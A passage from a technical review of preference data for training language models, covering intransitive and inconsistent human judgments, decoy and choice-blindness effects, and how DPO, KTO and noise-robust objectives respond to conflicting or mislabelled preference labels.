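Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute what such data show. They imagine an academic adviser who picks the alumni centre over the library for two thirds of meetings, the library over the coffee shop for two thirds, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre for two thirds. The adviser looks irrational but is simply choosing the nearer place each time, and teaches in a different building each day. If a person has a consistent ranking at every moment, and only the ranking changes, then any three options must satisfy

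$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1$$

The adviser just passes, with $2/3 + 2/3 - 1/3 = 1$. Another adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time, fails with $0.9 + 0.9 - 0.7 = 1.1$, even though that adviser's majority choices follow the consistent order A, B, C.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six students broke the inequality, but only one by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using prizes in present-day dollars, and again found one significant violation. *Risky decision making* also reports that several later studies failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and reached a different view, because many people's majority choices formed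 predictable cycles. Both findings could be right, since majority choices can form a cycle without breaking the inequality, as the first adviser's do. The inequality test also assumes that each choice is a random draw from the person's possible rankings, and Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts this approach with another method of analysis.

The dispute about the students has limited importance for reward learning. An annotator whose ranking shifts like the adviser's is logically consistent at every moment, but the resulting cycle still doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry model. A more general random utility model can reproduce the cycle, so the reanalysis supports fitting noisy choices without a theory of bias, as long as the fit uses such a model.

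Nobody seems to have published how often individual people's judgments of model outputs form cycles. Zhang and colleagues tested their preference model on a cyclic dataset, but it can't be used to estimate this rate, because they built the cycles by switching criteria between pairs, judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. Most direct measurements concern AI judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports intransitive judgments in 10.8% of cases for a small Llama 3 model, and Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found rates from 4.7% to 15.3% among AI judges of long answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains a model's cycles in the same way as the adviser's, as a mixture of several consistent rankings.

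### Choosing an answer and scoring it

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often chose a bet with a good chance of a modest win over one with a small chance of a large win, but put a higher price on the second bet. This pattern violates procedure invariance, the assumption that people's preferences stay the same however they are elicited. The training pipeline depends on that assumption.

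Tversky's 1969 paper contains a possible reason for such reversals. People who see options one at a time tend to form an overall impression of each, while people who see them together tend to compare them one feature at a time. The second process prefers $x$ to $y$ when

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x_i) - u_i(y_i)\big) > 0$$

where $u_i$ is the value of an option on feature $i$, and $\phi_i$ turns a difference on that feature into an advantage. If every $\phi_i$ is a straight line, the sum splits into a score for $x$ minus a score for $y$, and the two processes agree. Tversky proved that with three or more features, these preferences are always transitive only if every $\phi_i$ is a straight line. An annotator who shrugs off small differences in accuracy but cares a great deal about large ones doesn't meet that condition. Such a person has no score for each answer that would predict all of their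 comparisons.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, brought the question to model outputs. People and GPT-3.5 rated answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, on a seven-point scale. They also compared the answers in pairs, with the option of calling them equal. Bansal and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons and checked whether the two agreed. Their text puts the disagreement at 58% for people, but their table of human judgments implies 59.4%, and the 58% belongs to GPT-3.5. Ties account for most of it:

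| Human judgments of 500 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agree | 40.6% |
| Equal ratings, but one answer preferred in the comparison | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but called equal in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Someone can give both rice answers a 6 and still slightly prefer the short one, because a seven-point scale is too coarse to record the difference. Equal ratings followed by a preference are therefore not evidence of instability. The clearest inconsistencies are the opposite preferences, which make up 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both methods showed a preference.

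Even these reversals may not come from the change of procedure. Bansal and colleagues mention "the annotators responsible for rankings", which suggests that different people did the two tasks. They also found that one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called the answers equal. By the same scoring, the ratings and comparisons matched 63.1% of the time. Disagreement between the procedures was therefore about as common as disagreement between people using the same procedure, and the study can't separate the effect of changing the procedure from the effect of changing the person.

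The annotators' explanations don't settle the question either. In a case described in the abstract, people rated the denser answer higher but relied on accuracy when comparing answers. In a case from the main text, the people comparing answers preferred the dense one, while those rating them gave it a lower score.

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. In side-by-side judgments, the win rate was 33.9% for an Alpaca answer picked at random, 39.2% for the ratings-trained model's picks and 45.1% for the comparison-trained model's. When people rated the answers instead, the gains over a random pick were 5.0 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the other. Each model beat the other when people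 gave the kind of feedback it was trained on, though the 0.7-point lead under ratings, on 553 instructions, could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude only that training on comparisons had an advantage when people compared answers but not when they rated them.

### The other options on the menu

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. In their design, as *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes it, one group chooses between two comparable products, the target and the competitor. Another group also sees a decoy that is worse than the target in every respect, but not worse than the competitor in every respect. Hardly anyone should want the decoy, yet adding it makes people more likely to choose the target. No random utility model can explain this effect.

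*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that a decoy can reverse a choice without changing what the person cares about, because it changes how the other options rank on each attribute. In a simple version, an annotator compares a detailed answer, which is more complete, with a brief one, which is clearer. The annotator gives 60% of their attention to clarity and 40% to completeness, and an answer earns 0.6 points for each rival it beats on clarity and 0.4 for each it beats on completeness. With two answers, the brief one wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The decoy is a rambling copy of the detailed answer, less complete and less clear than the original but still more complete than the brief answer. When it is added, the detailed answer beats two rivals on completeness and one on clarity, for a total of 1.4. The brief answer beats two on clarity, for a total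 of 1.2, so the detailed answer now wins.

The decoy effect has been hard to find outside neat tables of product attributes. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) did not find it in a choice between lotteries with three possible outcomes each, perhaps because participants struggled to see that the decoy was worse. The same paper cites three studies, two from 2014 and one from 2021, in which the effect disappeared when the descriptions contained no numbers. Chatbot answers are also hard to compare at a glance and come without numbers, so these failures to find the effect are more relevant to annotation than the original result.

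No published experiment appears to have tested whether a decoy changes which chatbot answer people choose. The closest positive evidence comes from web search, where *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) found that users responded more favourably to a result when it appeared with a decoy, after controlling for the result's position on the page.

Testing AI systems is a poor substitute for that experiment. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a preregistered test of a commercial AI decision model, in which adding an option that resembled the wrong answer lowered the probability of the wrong answer. This is the opposite of the attraction effect and matches the bus puzzle, where near-duplicates split votes. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 preregistered studies, including one on attraction effects,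 on people and on language models instructed to imitate them. Across all the studies, the models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the people's, and one of the systematic errors was that the models' answers were too rational.

Most annotators see only two outputs at a time, so there is no third output to act as a decoy. Decoy effects are a greater risk for developers who show four or more outputs at once and record the favourite.

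### Rewording the question, or asking it again

People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues cite this finding by Tversky and Kahneman along with older work on surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, the answers people gave to the same question months apart were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

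Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in annotation. They needed data in which one person had judged the same or similar items more than once, which the most widely used preference datasets rarely contain. They found some in PRISM, where people talk to language models and score the replies out of 100, and in PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They counted a person's scores for two similar items as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

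Both figures overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had the same prompt and the same response. In nearly all the others, the prompt was the same but the model's answer was different, so an annotator may have had good reason to change the score. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs, by Ghafouri and colleagues' own analysis, one prompt is more harmful than the other. Most of the 240 gaps come from those four pairs, where a careful annotator should often give different scores.

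The remaining three PluriHarms pairs ask for the same thing in different words, so they are the fairest test of wording. On these, 71% of annotators' score pairs were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same annotator gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as a constructed preference that followed the surface wording. But the annotator may not have known what boron does in a reactor and may have taken the second request for an engineering problem, in which case the judgment was mistaken but not necessarily unstable. In a small follow-up survey with minimal changes of wording, about 13% of annotators gave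 inconsistent scores to equivalent prompts.

The strictest PRISM comparison keeps only the 44 pairs in which the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model. The two scores in each pair differ by 15 to 90 points. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another person scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache 89 and 15. It is hard to see what stable preference could produce either set of scores. However, PRISM participants begin a conversation by scoring replies from several models side by side, so the same greeting may have looked dull next to one set of replies and fine next to another.

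These cases show that scores can swing widely, but not how often they do. Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 pairs because they were inconsistent. The greeting alone can account for three of them, since its three scores form three pairs.

Inattention could explain some of the swings. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that 300 annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The annotators reread something in 54% of trials, which suggests some care, but they often skipped the later parts of responses. Someone who reads all of an answer one day and half of it another day could score it differently without having changed their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. However, annotators who pass a check may still skim elsewhere, and some of the examples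 Ghafouri and colleagues give look like careless reading.

### Justifying a choice one did not make

In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one and asked participants to explain their choice. Participants detected only 13% of the swaps, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

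In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the swap with chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After four of these choices, the next page showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

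One participant had preferred an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in its place wrongly called Lucifer a planet, but the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

But only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped answer in this way. Another 34.5% described the answer the person had actually chosen, even though the other one was on the screen, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. The people who described their actual choice evidently remembered something about it, and Wu suggests that this memory was implicit. They may have barely looked at the new page, or noticed something odd and carried on. Of all participants, 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation during the task or afterwards.

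The experiment tests how people justify their choices. The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary dataset would already have recorded the answer the person preferred. The result does give developers a reason to distrust written explanations as a check on labels, since an annotator can write a plausible defence of either answer. Wu goes further and infers that context shapes the preferences themselves, citing earlier studies in which swapped choices influenced what people chose later.

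Wu also found that participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of these pairs must be close calls. But the figure compares choices made by different people, each of whom might have made the same choice again a month later.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four categories and propose a different treatment for each. They classified the 44 PRISM cases using criteria that included whether the reply was clearly good or bad and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

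| Category | What lies behind the answer | Example, with scores | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A standard greeting: 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment that depends on which consideration comes to mind | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 | Ask a better question and interpret the answer with caution |
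| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that merely repeats the prompt: 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63, 85 | 1 | Train on it and allow for differences between people |

Ghafouri and colleagues put all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and similar small talk in the first category, and none of the 18 about subjective, value-laden or creative tasks. They take this as support for the taxonomy, but the pattern mostly follows from their method, because they classified cases partly by asking whether the content could support a preference. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data.

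Consistency checks also do not detect disagreements caused by ambiguous instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each applies their own meaning consistently, their disagreement can be mistaken for a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the remedy is to rewrite the question rather than build a personalised model for each annotator.

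Ghafouri and colleagues' main claim is that developers should find out whether responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. This challenges the voting rules and equilibrium methods as much as Bradley-Terry, because a fair way of combining preferences accomplishes little if many of the inputs aren't preferences. They accept that a noisy utility can be the right model for some unstable judgments. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference worth training on. They object that the model treats answers with no opinion behind them, and answers that depend on wording or screen position, in the same way.

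The objection is weaker for answers that are random. If people choose between two greetings at random, a reward model with enough data will give the greetings equal rewards, which is the right result if they are equally good. This happens even if nobody has first established that the annotators had no opinion. The labels waste money and add noise, but they don't bias the policy toward either greeting.

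Unstable answers are a bigger problem if they are skewed in one direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that this happens in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Part of that lean could be an effect of the scale. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale, so strict annotators would look more reliable even if everyone's opinions were equally firm. Removing any large group of annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, so the 18.6% means little without that comparison. Filtering out inconsistent annotators in this dataset also produces a stricter standard of harm, which makes it a decision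 about values as well as data quality. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

They also say their doubts apply least where one answer is clearly better, and most to questions about harm, politics or emotional support. A direct test would be to show the same annotator the same two answers twice, some weeks apart, with the order reversed and the instructions reworded for some of the repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers could include a small set of repeated items in ordinary annotation work, and Wu lists repeat testing among the next steps.

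## What inconsistent judgments do to the trained model

Developers can't remove every inconsistency, mistake and disagreement from a dataset, so the effect of these on the model depends partly on the training objective. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO works better than DPO when judgments conflict. They support this with a theorem about annotators who contradict each other, and by pointing out that KTO's updates shrink when a label strongly conflicts with the policy.

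### When annotators contradict each other

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer $a$, 40% prefer answer $b$, and the model can give no other answer. The reference model gives $a$ with probability 0.2 and $b$ with probability 0.8. DPO's loss is lowest when the implied rewards predict the split exactly, which requires

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

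where $p$ is the share who prefer $a$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds are $1.5^2 \times 0.25 = 0.5625$, so the fully trained policy gives $a$ only 36% of the time. The minority's answer remains the likelier one.

DPO has still learned the majority's preference correctly. The implied reward of $a$ is 0.41 higher than that of $b$, as a 60% preference implies in the Bradley-Terry model. The policy stops at 36% because such a slight preference doesn't justify moving further from the reference model. A single annotator who picked $a$ 60% of the time would produce the same result, so the effect doesn't depend on disagreement between annotators.

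For KTO, each comparison becomes two labelled outputs, so 60% of the labels on $a$ are desirable and 60% of those on $b$ are undesirable. If the two label weights both equal $\lambda$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda + \lambda(2p-1)\big[\sigma(u_b) - \sigma(u_a)\big]$$

where $u$ is $\beta$ times an answer's implied reward minus the reference point. Let $\delta$ be the log of the odds of $a$ against $b$ under the policy. The slope of the loss is then

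$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}}{\partial \delta} = -\beta\lambda(2p-1)\big[\pi(b)\,s_a + \pi(a)\,s_b\big], \qquad s = \sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)$$

At the start of training both $s$ terms are 0.25, so with $\lambda = 1$ the slope is −0.025 and the update moves the policy towards $a$. The theorem's argument for KTO is based on this update. But DPO's first update also moves the policy towards $a$, with a slope of −0.05. The theorem compares the policy that DPO eventually reaches with the direction of KTO's next step. A KTO run that ended early could also leave $b$ ahead.

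The result for DPO depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | DPO's final probability of $a$ | Reference odds for $b$ above which the minority's answer stays ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 2.25 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 5.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 58 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 3,325 to 1 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that $\beta = 0.1$ worked best for DPO in most settings. If $a$ and $b$ stand for two kinds of answer, such as brief and detailed, the problem arises at that setting only if the reference model writes the minority's kind more than 98% of the time, which is odds of about 58 to 1. With a narrower majority of 51%, odds of 1.5 to 1 are enough. If $a$ and $b$ are two particular passages, 58 to 1 is a difference of only about 4 nats in log probability, which a modest difference in length can easily produce. The minority's passage may then often remain the more likely one, but this hardly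 matters, because the policy is very unlikely to write either passage again word for word.

KTO errs in the other direction. Every term in its slope apart from the minus sign is positive, so the slope never changes sign. The reference point only affects the two $s$ terms. Since the training program holds it fixed during each update, it can slow the policy's movement but can't reverse it. The policy therefore moves, more and more slowly, towards always giving $a$, even though 40% of annotators prefer $b$. A 51% majority eventually produces the same policy as a 99% majority, but takes longer. DPO, by contrast, settles on a definite mixture as long as some annotators disagree. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

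The probability that the trained model gives the minority's preferred answer also depends on the label weights. If $\lambda_D$ is twice $\lambda_U$, the 40% of labels that call $b$ desirable outweigh the 60% that call it undesirable, and training pushes both answers up. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the same reference model, the policy then gives $a$ about 86% of the time. Developers normally adjust these weights to balance the dataset, so they could unintentionally change how often the model gives the minority's answer.

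### When preferences form a cycle

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO has better worst-case outcomes with intransitive feedback. Their theorem doesn't show this, because it concerns two answers, and a preference cycle needs at least three.

Take a brief, a detailed and a chatty answer, with the same number of comparisons for each pair. The brief answer beats the detailed one with frequency $q$, the detailed one beats the chatty one with frequency $q$, and the chatty one beats the brief one with frequency $q$. In KTO's data, the brief answer then gets $q + (1-q) = 1$ desirable label for every $(1-q) + q = 1$ undesirable label. With both weights at 1, its contribution to the loss is

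$$\big(1 - \sigma(u)\big) + \sigma(u) = 1$$

whatever the policy does. The same holds for the other two answers, so the average gradient is zero and the policy stays where it started, at the reference model.

DPO ends in the same place. At the reference model all implied rewards are zero, and the slope of the loss with respect to the brief answer's reward is

$$-\big(q - \tfrac12\big) - \big((1-q) - \tfrac12\big) = 0$$

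The loss is convex in the rewards, so this is its minimum. Even if every comparison followed the cycle, a model trained with either objective would learn nothing from it.

Actual training processes the data in random batches, so the forces cancel only on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect chance in training to leave one option in a cycle with a slightly higher reward, which explains why their PPO-trained model settled on an arbitrary colour.

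KTO also has no advantage over DPO when the cycle is uneven. In the earlier example, the detailed answer wins 55% of its comparisons and the other two win 47.5% each. KTO pushes the detailed answer up and the others down, so it favours the same answer as DPO. Both methods give each answer a single implied reward. Huang and colleagues point out that even reward models that score several qualities separately, such as ArmoRM, have this limitation, because they add up the scores before comparing answers.

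*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a cycle must exist whenever no answer beats all the others, but that cycles can also exist when one answer does. In that case, a cycle among the remaining answers does not change which answer most people prefer.

### Mistakes look like minorities

Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO's fading pull protects the policy from mislabelled data, but this protection starts late. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pull falls to half its maximum only when the implied reward is about 18 nats from the reference point. Every implied reward is zero at the start of training, so a wrong label pulls as hard as a right one. If training makes only one pass through the data, the model learns from the early mistakes at nearly full strength.

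The fading can also suppress correct labels. Suppose most annotators reward a fluent answer that repeats a common medical error, and one doctor rejects it. Once the policy has become much more likely to give such answers, the doctor's label has little effect. Because of this risk of underfitting, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better when preference data contain little noise or intransitivity. They recommend KTO when the data contain a lot of either.

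*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that DPO is not robust to mislabelled pairs and introduces a version in which the influence of an extreme outlier falls to zero. This version can also identify which labels are likely to be wrong.

A firmer guarantee comes from the symmetry of the loss. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ always equals a constant $K$. If random mistakes reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the expected loss is

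$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

When the two label weights in KTO's loss are equal, the losses for calling the same output desirable and undesirable add up to a constant. Mistaken labels then shrink every difference in loss by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same as long as the fraction of reversed labels, $\varepsilon$, is below one half. With 20% of labels reversed, training pushes the model in the same direction with 60% of the strength. DPO's logistic loss does not have this constant sum.

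The guarantee assumes unlimited data. In a test with 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was the better one, reversing 40% of the labels cut accuracy from 91% to 69% with a symmetric sigmoid loss and from 90% to 58% with the logistic loss.

Nishimori and colleagues also show that symmetric losses recover the order of the rewards but not their size, which is why KTO ignores the size of a majority. If everyone prefers $a$ but 40% of clicks are accidental, the dataset is identical to one in which 40% of people really prefer $b$. An objective that recovers the right answer in the first case must therefore ignore the minority's preference in the second. Anyone who chooses KTO for its robustness is assuming that most disagreement is error.

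### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one based on Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). The test set of 8,552 pairs kept its original labels.

The average margin between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Accuracy changed little. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%, although these models reversed 11% and 20% of the preferences of the model trained without swapped labels. Such reversals can have little effect on accuracy if most of them involve close pairs, which the original model often got wrong too.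 Developers who monitor only accuracy could easily miss these changes.

However, a smaller margin isn't necessarily damage, because a Bradley-Terry model should become less certain when labels become less reliable. If the true lead is small, randomly swapping 25% of the labels should halve the margin, and if the true lead is 3, swapping about 15% is enough. DeBERTa's result falls within this range, while Gemma's margin shrank less than the calculation predicts. Halving every reward has the same effect on the best RLHF policy as doubling $\beta$, so a developer who tunes $\beta$ could undo a uniform shrinkage. Some answers also change places in the ranking, which is more worrying.

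Wu also found that random errors in the labels led to a bias toward longer answers. In the model trained on clean labels, reward had a correlation of 0.16 with answer length. When Wu swapped half the labels, which left them with no information about quality, the rank correlation with length rose to 0.39.

Wu also found that swapping the 30% of pairs with the largest margins left most of the reward signal intact, while swapping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. With DeBERTa, the swaps on close pairs reversed 40% of the clean model's preferences, compared with 23% for the swaps on clear pairs. Swapping close pairs did more harm, even though one would expect their labels to be the least informative, because the test reversed every label in the group and so trained the model to make fine distinctions the wrong way round. An annotator who guessed would reverse only about half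 of them.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested milder label errors. Its method collects extra labels for which of two preferences is stronger, and the simulated annotators confused preferences of similar strength more often than clearly different ones. The method was robust to these mistakes, but uniform random noise lowered its win rate. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also got better results by training suitably on close pairs. This and Wu's result suggest that close pairs contain useful information and developers shouldn't simply discard them.

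Wu tested whether the weaker reward models would choose worse answers by using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. For each of 200 prompts, a separate Gemma model wrote up to 64 answers, and the clean reward model scored the chosen ones. Selection with clean labels improved this score by 0.335, but the improvement shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and there was none at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer looking only at those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

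The disappearance at 50% was inevitable, because those labels were random. The decline at lower levels is more informative, but the clean reward model is a poor measure of it. That model was trained on the same dataset, including its existing mistakes, and it scores any selection lower if it departs from the model's ranking, even if people would prefer the result. Wu also notes that best-of-N selection is simpler than full reinforcement learning, which could exploit a faulty reward model further.

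The "clean" data also contained wrong labels. In HH-RLHF, researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of pairs. Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong, but if both groups erred independently at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 24%. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding noise to an already noisy dataset.

### Objectives designed for noisy labels

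Several groups have compared DPO with losses designed for mislabelled pairs. rDPO corrects the loss using an estimate of the share of reversed labels. FA-DPO, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimates the probability that each pair's label is reversed. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also tested rDPO among other methods.

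| Experiment | Method | Win rate (%), original labels | Win rate (%), 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues, Anthropic HH | DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 |
| | Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 82.1 |
| *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, HH | DPO | 85.4 | 69.8 |
| | rDPO | 88.0 | 84.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | DPO | 67.0 | 64.4 |
| | FA-DPO | 66.9 | 69.8 |
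| Xu and colleagues, HH_Golden | DPO | 87.0 | 26.9 |
| | FA-DPO | 88.7 | 78.6 |

The first two experiments trained models of the same family and size, yet DPO lost 5 points in one and 16 in the other. They measured win rates against different opponents, which may account for part of the gap. Their results also differ on whether rDPO helps. Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the exact share of reversed labels, and it did no better than DPO. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that rDPO helped. At the highest level of noise, it won 40.0% of comparisons with a model trained on clean labels, while DPO won 34.5%.

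DPO's win rate on HH_Golden had already fallen from 87% to 34% when only 10% of labels were reversed, although its implied rewards still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, ranking accuracy fell from 68% to 52% while the win rate hardly changed. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy writes, which supports Wu's warning with a different kind of evidence.

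Xu and colleagues used a rule based on features of each pair, such as the length of its answers, to decide which labels to reverse. This is more realistic than reversing labels uniformly at random, but it also suited FA-DPO, which used length to look for reversals. FA-DPO would work less well on mistakes that depend on something it doesn't measure.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the policy itself to check the labels, by comparing the gap between a pair's two implied rewards with the recent average gap. If this comparison strongly contradicts a label, training pushes partly in the opposite direction. If the evidence is weak, training discourages a large gap between the two rewards. The method won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next best method.

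KTO gives less weight to a label that the policy contradicts, while PLC-DPO can reverse the label. Reversing it is useful if the label was an accidental error. But if the policy has already learned a bias that most annotators share, the labels it contradicts may be the correct ones.

None of the experiments in the table includes KTO, and direct comparisons with DPO give mixed results. In *SeaPO* (2025), KTO improved modestly on pairs that contained two correct answers, while DPO's results fluctuated. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* found that KTO did not outperform DPO with either Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B. In Cho and colleagues' main test, a paired version of KTO averaged a 57% win rate against DPO across seven benchmarks with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, but only 49% and 51% with two Qwen models. All three models trained on the same UltraFeedback data, so noise in that data alone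 can't explain when KTO does better.

### When the errors lean one way

Random swaps of fewer than half the labels leave the majority's verdict intact, but a bias that annotators share can reverse it.

Suppose careful readers would prefer the short rice answer because it contains the safety warning, but 60% of hurried annotators choose the long one because it is friendlier. DPO learns a mild preference for the long answer, while KTO drifts towards giving it every time. KTO's tendency to follow the majority, which is useful when a minority of annotators are careless, here suppresses the preference of a careful minority.

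Theories of noisy labels have difficulty with annotators who favour one model regardless of quality. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. This annotator is wrong every time the older model's answer is better. The paper's proof doesn't cover this example because it requires each type of error to occur less than half the time.

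FA-DPO cannot represent such a bias either. Its features include the average length of the two answers and how much their lengths differ, but not which answer is longer, so it can learn that annotators make more mistakes when the lengths differ greatly, but not that they wrongly favour the longer answer. Xu and colleagues also assume that people's underlying choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that mistakes come from outside influences such as distraction. If the bias is part of how people judge, the method will treat it as a preference.

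Inconsistency can be linked to systematically higher or lower ratings. In the PluriHarms data that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, more inconsistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65). Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts, so a model trained on those verdicts would learn the opposite judgment for the affected prompts depending on whether the developer kept these annotators in the dataset.

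A shift towards leniency doesn't prove that inconsistent annotators have more permissive values. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who answers at random averages 50. If careful annotators average 70, the random answers lower the mean even though nobody intended to be lenient. In a pairwise comparison with the order shuffled, random clicks favour neither answer on average. Careless answers can therefore bias ratings but cancel out in pairwise comparisons, so an experiment that only swaps pairwise labels can't reveal this bias.

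Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each person's labels by a measure of reliability instead of removing people. This would make the change less abrupt, but the verdicts would still become stricter. Developers also couldn't easily avoid the problem by recruiting more consistent annotators, because annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little of how consistent they were.

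## Does the psychology explain the results?

KTO tolerates wrong labels because its loss flattens for outputs far from the reference point. The flattening curve came from prospect theory, but an engineer who didn't know the theory might have chosen one too. KTO's results could therefore mean that the loss works because it resembles the way evaluators perceive gains and losses, or that prospect theory happened to suggest a good loss function that works for reasons unrelated to human psychology.

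Ethayarajh and colleagues lean towards the literal reading in their conclusion, where they suggest that "human-aware" losses work partly because they reflect human biases in decision-making. They qualify this in a footnote, explaining that they chose the term by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, which engineers design around the limits of a chip, and that they do not claim a simple loss function is fully aware of human behaviour. They also write that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

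### What KTO keeps from prospect theory

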